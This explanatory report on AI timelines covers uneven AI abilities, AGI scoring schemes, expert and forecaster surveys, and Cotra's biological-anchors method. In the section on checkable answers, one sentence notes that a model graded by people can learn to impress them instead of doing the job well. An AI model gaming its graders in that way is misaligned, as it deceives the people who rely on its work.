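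OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, has a more complicated status. The question is whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, gives a proof that it can, along with a Lean version. The proof uses an outside force acting on the fluid, which the official problem allows, but many mathematicians care more about the version without one. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper on that version. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a day later they still hadn't released a calculation that the argument depends on.

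So the version with a force is proved, but outsiders could not yet check the other. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not made a prize decision on either. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, still refers to "claims" about Navier–Stokes and stresses that the prizes require human understanding as well as a correct proof.

OpenAI's method is a good example of copies at work. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI set agents on all the open Millennium problems and had a Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI put the number of agents at 10,000, according to TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents may have had some help. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent almost a year on closely related problems, and OpenAI began after hearing rumours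 of a breakthrough. Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had trained on their sessions with OpenAI's coding tool and got no answer.

Even within mathematics, AI's abilities are uneven. In August, Alpöge posted a paper of nearly 100 pages, written using Claude, on a long-standing question about the six-dimensional sphere. The Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid, quoted in Quanta Magazine, found it very poorly written. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Still, the best systems are now plainly above human level at finding proofs.

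### Medicine, memory and the road

AI also did very well on simulated medical cases. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study published in *Science* in which Microsoft's system and generalist physicians worked through such cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system got 83% right and the physicians 36%, even though the physicians could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system got 80% right and the physicians 47%.

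The gap on the hard cases probably overstates the system's advantage, since a generalist would normally consult a specialist on them. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the system easily outperformed the doctors on those too. But the study tested diagnosis from information on a screen, using cases with a recorded correct answer. A doctor also has to notice that a patient looks grey, persuade them to take their pills and remember them the next year.

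Remembering across long periods is still a serious weakness. A standard language model stops learning when its training ends. It can process a lot of text at once, but it carries nothing from one session to the next unless an outside system stores notes and supplies them later. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested models on tasks that depended on earlier sessions. Without such a system, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed none of them. That result was almost inevitable, since even a very intelligent model can't recall a figure it has no record of, but it shows a difference from people, who can remember a price they agreed the day before without a separate filing system.

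Adding a memory store only partly fixes this. *DyadMem* (2026) tested 20 models on keeping and using memories of their work with a user. Given the right memories, the models answered between 79% and 96% of questions correctly. When they had to keep their own, the average fell to 57% for the closed models and 48% for those with downloadable weights. The downloadable models saved only about 15% of what they should have. The models could reason well enough about the past but were bad at picking out what would matter later, a skill that is a large part of what makes someone useful after a year in a job.

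Driving shows a different kind of unevenness. Waymo's driverless cars are safer than people on an ordinary day, but they sometimes fail in unusual situations that most drivers would understand at a glance. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Yet on 11 November, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide.

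### Scoring ten abilities separately

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this unevenness. Their definition compares a system with a well-educated adult in ten areas, which are drawn from over a century of psychological research into which mental abilities tend to go together in people. Evaluators award up to 10 points in each area for success at smaller tasks. For example, a system might have to recall yesterday's grocery list to earn points for long-term memory storage.

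| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

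The total score, which makes GPT-5 look a bit more than halfway to AGI, can be misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with no long-term memory could still score 90% overall, even though this gap would severely limit it. They recommend reporting all ten scores.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging because it lets a strength in one area make up for a complete absence in another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. By this method GPT-5's total is 0%, because its score for memory storage is zero. If that score rose to 1 point out of 10, the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 58%, while the geometric mean would jump from 0% to about 49%.

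The scale also has a ceiling, because it measures ability only up to the level of a highly proficient educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, and a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10 points. None of the progress described above would therefore raise the mathematics score.

Later models don't seem to have official scores. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the original figures in November. The 57% is a score for a model from 2025, so it doesn't measure the current state of AI.

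### Why checkable answers may produce this unevenness

AI is strongest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and the way companies train models may be much of the reason. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a checker grades each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The proof checker Lean can grade proofs and tests can grade programs, so training can continue without a person reading the attempts.

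Suppose a model succeeds at some type of problem once in a thousand attempts. In 10,000 attempts it will succeed about ten times, but it can learn from those successes only if a checker can pick them out from the plausible failures. A business strategy is hard to check because it may take years to succeed or fail, and luck may decide the result. People can grade such work, but they're slow, they disagree, and a model can learn to impress them instead of doing the job well.

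A checker also makes copies much more useful after training. If each attempt at a problem has a probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* at one in a thousand and 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.995%. The problem is then nearly certain to be solved, provided something can pick out the right answer. Ten thousand business plans are not much use if one is brilliant but nobody can tell which. Real attempts aren't independent, since copies tend to make the same mistakes, but repeated attempts still help more when the right answer can be identified.

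This would explain why a model can write a correct proof that is miserable to read. Lean checks whether each step follows, not whether a mathematician will enjoy the proof or learn from it.

Automatic checking can't be the whole explanation, though. No computer can check whether a conversation is good, yet models are excellent at conversation, probably because they have so much human writing to imitate. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute high scores in knowledge, reading and mathematics to vast training data. Memory is weak because the model's design doesn't let it keep learning. Skills learned on checkable problems may also carry over to other problems, and whether they carry over far enough is one of the main disagreements about how soon strong AI will arrive.

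### No single date for human level

Today's AI systems are reaching human level in different abilities at different times. They have already passed it in proving theorems but haven't reached it in remembering last month's work. A brain emulation, by contrast, would reach human level on a single day. Anyone forecasting when AI will reach human level therefore has to specify which abilities are required, and the predicted date then depends heavily on whether those abilities improve together.

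Two forecasters could agree about each of the ten abilities and still disagree about whether AGI is likely by 2030, because that also depends on whether the abilities arrive together. Suppose both give each ability a 90% chance of reaching human level by then. If the abilities all arrive or fail to arrive together, as one might expect from a general agent, the chance of having all ten is also 90%. If they're independent, which is closer to Drexler's services, the chance is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%.

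From GPT-4 to GPT-5, scores improved in seven of the ten abilities but did not change for speed or either kind of long-term memory. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to close every remaining gap except memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. Khoja, who worked on the definition with Hendrycks, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. To score that high, even a model with full marks in the other nine abilities would need more than half the points for memory storage. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

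## Asking experts: the AI Impacts surveys and the LEAP panel

The simplest way to estimate when strong AI will arrive is to ask people who might know. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys LEAP, its panel of experts and proven forecasters. Both surveys have produced dates close to 2050. But AI Impacts also got 2116 from what looks like the same question, so neither survey's date means much unless you know how it was produced.

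### Getting a date out of thousands of researchers

AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024 (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). For the 2023 round, the team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could find contact details for who had published in the past year at six leading AI research venues. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

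About 15% of the people contacted took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. This biases the results if the people who replied think differently from those who didn't. The team tried to prevent this by paying respondents and describing the topic vaguely as "the future of AI progress". They also looked up who hadn't replied and found that researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were somewhat less likely to take part than average. Those who did take part expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Checks like this can't detect researchers who ignored the invitation because they find the subject silly, though AI Impacts doubts that there were many.

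Half of the respondents got the fixed-probabilities form and said how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half got the fixed-years form and gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Grace and colleagues then turned each person's three points into a smooth curve, using the gamma distribution. It gives the probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years as:

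P(*t*) = (1 / Γ(*k*)) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*t*/θ</sup> *x*<sup>*k*−1</sup> *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> d*x*

Here *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over more or fewer years, and Γ(*k*) scales it so that the probability approaches 100%. A computer finds the values of *k* and θ that bring the curve closest to the three points. For example, the median answers to the fixed-probabilities form for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years. With *k* = 1.5 and θ = 16.9, the curve closely matches them, reaching 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53.

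Finally, Grace and colleagues averaged the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. For HLMI they had 1,714 curves, and the mean reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

The two forms of the question gave very different dates. People who got fixed probabilities put HLMI 17 years away, and people who got fixed years put it 34 years away, which means 2040 or 2057. The published date of 2047 gives both forms equal weight, because nobody knows which produces better forecasts. The earlier surveys had the same problem.

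One plausible reason is that the fixed-probabilities form assumes the milestone will be 90% likely at some point, so people who doubt it will ever happen still have to give a year. On the other form, they can answer 0%.

### The drop after ChatGPT

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, moving from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year it moved up by thirteen years, to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys.

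The 2023 survey also covered six venues instead of two, but differences of opinion among the new respondents don't seem to explain the drop, since Grace and colleagues found that adding venues had no notable effect on the answers. The drop also doesn't depend on how they combined the two forms, because even the later of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

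So researchers did change their minds, but it's less clear what about. Both surveys asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. On average, the expected dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier, and 11 of them moved later. Most of the tasks were already expected in less than a decade, so their dates had less room to move. Still, it's hard to explain a drop of a third in the wait for HLMI by such small changes. The drop looks more like a change in researchers' general feeling about AI than a new calculation.

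The title of the 2024 results describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates moved closer again. AI Impacts was still preparing those results in October 2025, and in April 2026 Sarma and colleagues treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The 2047 date that people quote as the view of AI researchers reflects opinions from October 2023.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

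Grace and colleagues asked 774 people about full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns every occupation rather than every task. The mean probability of FAOL reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. The 50% date was 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, which put it at 2164, but 69 years later than the 50% date for HLMI.

Respondents put FAOL long after HLMI, but it should arrive no later than HLMI. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too.

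The conflict is clearest in the raw answers to the fixed-years form. The median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job in the same period. That is consistent with the FAOL answer, since automating one occupation should be more likely than automating all of them. But HLMI requires AI to do "every task", including an AI researcher's work, so it can't make sense to give HLMI the higher chance.

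Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap, but suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. If respondents expected a war or some other disaster to halt AI research, they would have predicted a later date for FAOL. A quick calculation suggests that this can't explain much of the gap. The median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, while the median chance of FAOL was only 10% even within 50 years. For disruption alone to reduce 50% to 10%, respondents would have to think that a disaster big enough to stop AI research was about 80% likely, since 50% × (1 − 0.8) = 10%. They don't seem to have been nearly that pessimistic, since roughly two thirds of them thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, which would be an odd view if they expected it never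 to arrive.

Some respondents may also have misread the question and estimated when companies would actually replace all their workers, even though it told them to think about feasibility. 80,000 Hours suggests that they may have pictured a world in which machines are better at every task but people still work as priests. Such misreadings could explain some of the very late dates.

The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before they got to FAOL, respondents had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents asked about HLMI went straight to "every task" without first considering specific jobs, which may have made HLMI seem closer.

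There's no good reason to prefer the 2116 forecast just because the people behind it had thought about more examples, even though you'd normally expect thinking about specific cases to improve a forecast. The jobs that respondents most often named as the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), ahead of science (77) and healthcare (56). AI researchers apparently thought that work like their own would be automated last, but it's some of the work that AI has since taken on fastest.

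### Putting the two answers together

Most readers hear only about the earlier date, the one for HLMI. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) looked at 20 academic articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven of them gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Adamczewski's solution is to treat the two questions as different wordings of one question and pool the answers with equal weight. He also took the median of everyone's probabilities in each year, where Grace and colleagues had taken the mean. His results are in the last row below, with his figures for the original method above them. (For FAOL, he gets a 50% date slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

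| Question and method | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled answers reach 80% earlier than either question does separately, which is a result of using the median. If a quarter of respondents think the milestone will essentially never happen, the mean of everyone's probabilities can't get above about 75%, no matter how sure the others are. The median can still get close to 100%, because it doesn't depend on how extreme the doubters are.

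In the early years, using the median instead of the mean has the opposite effect and lowers the probability. If three people give 1%, 5% and 90% for some year, the mean is 32% and the median is 5%. A few people who are confident that strong AI is close can raise the mean a lot, which is partly why the 20% date for HLMI is as early as 2031.

Neither method is obviously right. The median ignores how high the 90% answer is, which is a mistake if the person who gave it knows something that the other two don't, but the mean gives that person too much influence if they're just overconfident. Adamczewski chose the median largely for convenience and has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

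He is more confident that the gamma curves were a poor choice. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly. The combined result barely changed, so this flaw doesn't explain why the survey's dates are hard to interpret.

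The bigger problem is how much the researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's pooled results, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%, and the chance by 2103 anywhere from 25% to 100%.

Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 and by 2100 formed two clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%, with few in between. The average date of 2116 falls between the two groups, so it represents very few people's views.

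Some of this spread comes from the wording, since people who got different forms gave different answers. Adamczewski raises the possibility that many respondents have no fixed view on this question. He pools the answers anyway, because readers will remember a single result whatever he does. That's a fair point, but pooling works only if the two questions mean the same thing to the people who answer them. If half of them were thinking about desk work and the other half about plumbing, the pooled date of 2073 isn't an estimate for either. His advice to give a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, is better than giving any single year.

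### LEAP's definition and dates

LEAP combines researchers, industry leaders, economists and policy experts with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts about near-term events. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, so its answers are two and a half years newer than the 2047 figure. As before, LEAP's AGI must beat top-10% professionals at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the full wording, which adds that the system must be commercially available and reach this standard in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system is compared with how well people did their jobs in 2025.

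The word "every" makes this stricter than it sounds in summaries. Take the imaginary remote worker from the first part of this report, which beats top professionals at 95% of desk work. It meets the definition only if its failures are spread thinly across occupations. If most of the missing 5% is what air traffic controllers do, it isn't AGI. A system that a company keeps for its own use doesn't count either, however capable it is. (A footnote to the institute's summary describes the milestone more loosely, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Beating the best human is a good deal harder than beating the 90th percentile.)

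The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

Multiplying each of the experts' probabilities by 0.8 gives the overall chances:

| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
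|---|---:|---:|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. If it rises steadily between those dates, the experts' true median is around 2057, not 2050. This is approximate, because multiplying the median answers to two questions doesn't give exactly the same result as multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median.

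### Forecasting what a panel will say

The panellists forecast whether most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists, not whether it would exist. This makes their forecasts possible to score, unlike predictions such as "AGI 2027". The institute can easily ask its panel every year, whereas testing a machine against top professionals in every desk job would be a huge project.

The disadvantage is that the panel's opinion can differ from reality. If you're confident that AGI will arrive in 2040, but you think people will argue about it for five years, the right answer to LEAP's question is 2045. You'd also have to guess who will be on the panel by then, which is hard for a date as distant as 2090.

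Questions like this are also easy to misreport, as happened with one of LEAP's first results. In 2025, the institute gave panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cures for cancer, among other things. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on a discussion forum, said the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

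A commenter pointed out that the experts had answered a different question, and another forum member, titotal, agreed. The experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Their average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which is an expected share of votes rather than a probability.

Two panellists could both answer 23% for different reasons. Anna is sure that the panel will split, with 23% choosing "rapid" and most of the others choosing "moderate". She thinks there's almost no chance that "rapid" will be the majority view. Ben thinks the outcome will be so obvious that everyone will agree, with a 23% chance that they'll all choose "rapid". The original wording would be right if every expert thought like Ben, but the answers don't show how many did.

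The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 AGI question doesn't have this flaw, because experts had to estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. The 80% is therefore a real probability, though it is about the panel's opinion.

### Does it help to know about AI, or to be good at forecasting?

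AI researchers understand the technology, but they aren't necessarily good at forecasting it. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours points out that researchers can publish AI papers by specialising in one type of algorithm, without thinking about broad trends across the field. Their job doesn't require them to put probabilities on dates and later check how accurate they were. Superforecasters have done this, but mostly for political and economic events a year or so away, and nobody has a track record on questions that take thirty years to resolve.

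In LEAP, the difference between superforecasters and experts was small. The superforecasters' median for AGI was three years earlier than the experts', and they also expected faster progress in the near term. The median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

That may be a recent development. In both 2025 and 2026, the institute asked panellists to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among panellists who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which closed roughly half of the gap. They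 were probably both responding properly to new evidence, as good forecasters do, and learning what the experts already knew about AI.

The two groups still disagree about how fast progress could get. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether the AI progress of 2018 to 2024 could be repeated in two years. The median estimate of the chance was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. In scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters raised their estimate to 18%. If "forecasters" here means the superforecasters, as it seems to, much of the disagreement is about whether AI will get that good at research rather than what would happen next.

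Two other groups of forecasters give much earlier dates than LEAP. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many people, has a question on AGI with nearly 2,000 responses. As of February 2026, these forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. Both dates had moved two years later over the previous year, but in 2020 the median was still fifty years away. Samotsvety, a small team of very successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030 in a 2023 forecast.

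| Group | Year of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | FAOL | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | LEAP's AGI | about 40% by 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 2026 | LEAP's AGI | about 40% by 2047 |
| 33 superforecasters (80,000 Hours) | 2022 | Metaculus's AGI | 25% by 2048 |
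| Samotsvety (80,000 Hours) | 2023 | Metaculus's AGI | 28% by 2030 |
| Metaculus (80,000 Hours) | 2026 | Metaculus's AGI | 50% by 2033 |

Definitions probably explain part of the gap between Metaculus and LEAP, but it's hard to say how much. The Metaculus definition requires general robotic abilities, which LEAP's doesn't, and that should make the Metaculus date later. But it doesn't require a system to work independently on long projects or have new scientific ideas. 80,000 Hours thinks a model could meet the Metaculus definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

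The most useful comparison is between Samotsvety and the 33 superforecasters from 2022, because both groups had proven forecasting skill and used the same definition. Their estimates were still almost twenty years apart. One difference is that the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, and Samotsvety's own estimate moved considerably earlier between 2022 and 2023. The other is that Samotsvety had engaged much more deeply with AI.

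People who already think AI is a big deal are more likely to study it and to forecast it on Metaculus, so the short timelines of good forecasters who study AI may partly reflect who chooses to study it. This selection effect is weaker in the AI Impacts survey, which went to everyone who had published at the chosen venues. It is strongest among the heads of AI companies, who say AGI is two to five years away. They have seen the next models before anyone else, but they also have an incentive to predict AGI soon because they need to raise money.

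Forecasting skill should help most with mistakes like the one the AI Impacts respondents made, since someone used to working with probabilities should notice that machines can't be more likely to manage every task than to manage a single job. Knowledge of AI should help more with judging whether a particular obstacle, such as memory, is likely to be overcome soon. LEAP's panel has both and its forecast is much more recent, so it deserves more weight than the 2023 survey's forecast of 2047. Even so, its experts' middle 50% runs from 2039 to 2065, and that range excludes the one-in-five chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century.

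The choice of question also seems to matter more than who answers it. Experts and superforecasters on the same panel, using the same definition, gave dates three years apart. Asking AI researchers for probabilities instead of years moved their date by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69. AI Impacts says its results are rough estimates, and defends collecting them because every policy on AI already rests on somebody's guess. That seems right, but guesses that move by decades when the question is reworded are too unreliable for choosing between planning for 2035 and planning for 2060.

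## Estimating from the brain: Cotra's biological anchors

A forecaster can try to calculate a date for strong AI instead of asking people for one. This involves estimating how much computing power strong AI would need and when somebody will be able to afford it. The human brain is the natural basis for the first estimate.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg all estimated when human-level AI would arrive by comparing the speed of computers with the speed of the brain. Moravec predicted 2010 in 1988, then changed his answer to 2040 in 1999. Kurzweil and Legg both predicted the late 2020s in about 2000, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Moravec's forecast of computer speed was almost exactly right, but human-level AI didn't arrive when computers reached that speed. One thing he had left out was training, which takes far more computing than running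 the finished model.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020), a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model. Many copies of such a model would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A model could do that without matching people at nearly everything, so this isn't quite strong AI, but most of Cotra's estimates assume a model about as powerful as a human brain. The report, which most people call Bio Anchors, became the best-known timeline forecast of the early 2020s.

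### How much computing does a brain do?

Cotra took an estimate of the brain's computing speed from a colleague's report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and considered four ways of estimating that speed.

Carlsmith relied most on counting the brain's parts. A brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, and a signal crosses each one about once a second. If matching each signal takes one FLOP, matching 10<sup>15</sup> synapses takes about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second. A signal might take more or less computation than that, and he found anything from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP a second plausible.

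He also looked at parts of the brain whose work computers can already partly do, such as the retina, and scaled up to the whole brain. He gave this method less weight because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

Physics sets a rough upper limit on how much the brain can compute. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at body temperature, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than that many operations a second. Carlsmith didn't think this argument was conclusive. He also hadn't carefully checked his fourth method, which is based on how much information moves around the brain.

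Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and put the chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10%. In 2020, a chip that could do 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second cost about $10,000, so $100,000 would have bought enough chips to match his central estimate. But nobody had the software to run on them, and since modern AI software is produced by training, the next step was to estimate what training would cost.

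### From running a brain to training one

Cotra started by assuming that the model would need ten times as much computation as the brain, because AI would use it less efficiently. That means 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP for each second of thinking at human speed. The reasoning was partly that evolved things often outperform designed ones, and partly based on comparisons between AI systems and animals. For example, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar seemed about as impressive as a honeybee. Scott Alexander, reviewing the report in *Biological Anchors* (2022), reasonably asked in what way the two were equally impressive.

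The cost of training then depends on three things:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second of thinking, *D* is the number of examples the model learns from, and *H* is how many seconds of thinking each example takes. Cotra estimated from past experiments that *D* grows as the number of parameters raised to the power of about 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as many examples. For a brain-sized model, *F* × *D* comes to roughly 10<sup>30</sup>.

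Cotra was least sure about *H*, the horizon, which is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it's getting better or worse. (METR's time horizon instead measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do.) A slot machine gives feedback in a second, but it might take ten years to tell whether the founder of a new company made good decisions. If each example takes about nine hours, or 3 × 10<sup>4</sup> seconds, training needs about 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP.

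A long task doesn't necessarily need a long horizon. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language account of the method by Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's boss at the time, gives the example of an essay. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence could write a whole essay one sentence at a time, without practising on whole essays. It's much less clear that it could run a research programme that way. Cotra therefore used three ranges for the horizon: up to about 17 minutes, from there to 12 days, and from there to 32 years.

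These gave three of the six "anchors". The other three come from biology more directly:

- **Lifetime.** A brain doing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in all. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, because AI needs far more data than people do. GPT-3, for instance, learned from about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading.
- **Genome.** The human genome holds about 750 million bytes. If a model needed only that many parameters, it would need far fewer examples, although Cotra assumed that each would take years.
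- **Evolution.** Animals have had neurons for about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. Cotra assumed 10<sup>21</sup> creatures alive at any time, each with the brainpower of a nematode worm, about 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP a second. Multiplying these gives 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

Cotra then gave each anchor a weight, the probability that it's roughly the right one. The typical requirements below come from a summary by the research group Epoch AI, and the weights come from Cotra's text.

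| Anchor | Typical training requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Brain-sized model, short horizon | 10<sup>32</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Brain-sized model, medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Brain-sized model, long horizon | 10<sup>37</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these is enough | more than 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

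Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% because it implied that strong AI was already feasible. AlphaStar's training took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and cost around $1 million. If a few thousand times as much computing were enough, Cotra thought, some rich company would probably have built transformative AI already, or at least something far more valuable than anything on sale.

The evolution anchor, by contrast, seems too high because AI appears to learn more efficiently than evolution did. AlphaStar's training used less computation than evolution used in one second. If AI learned as inefficiently as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals, but it played StarCraft very well.

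The genome anchor is the strangest of the six. Alexander pointed out that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times the size of ours, so we can't infer much about intelligence from genome size. Cotra also doubted that researchers could quickly design anything as compact as a genome that grows into a brain.

With these weights, the middle of the combined estimate falls in the medium-horizon range, about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the largest training runs of 2020.

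### When could somebody pay for it?

In 2020, a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. A training run of 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more money than exists. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

- The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years.
- Better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years.
- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

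Alexander estimates, for example, that spending would reach about $100 billion by 2040 on Cotra's assumptions. The price of computing would have halved eight times, so each dollar would buy 256 times as much as in 2020, and $100 billion would buy about 2.6 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. If better algorithms also halved the compute requirement eight times, effective compute would be another 256 times larger, or about 6.6 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. This is enough for the short-horizon anchor and almost enough for the genome anchor, but about fifty times too little for the medium-horizon anchor.

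Each anchor gives a wide range of possible compute requirements, so Cotra calculated the probability for each year that the available compute would be enough. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid sounding too precise.

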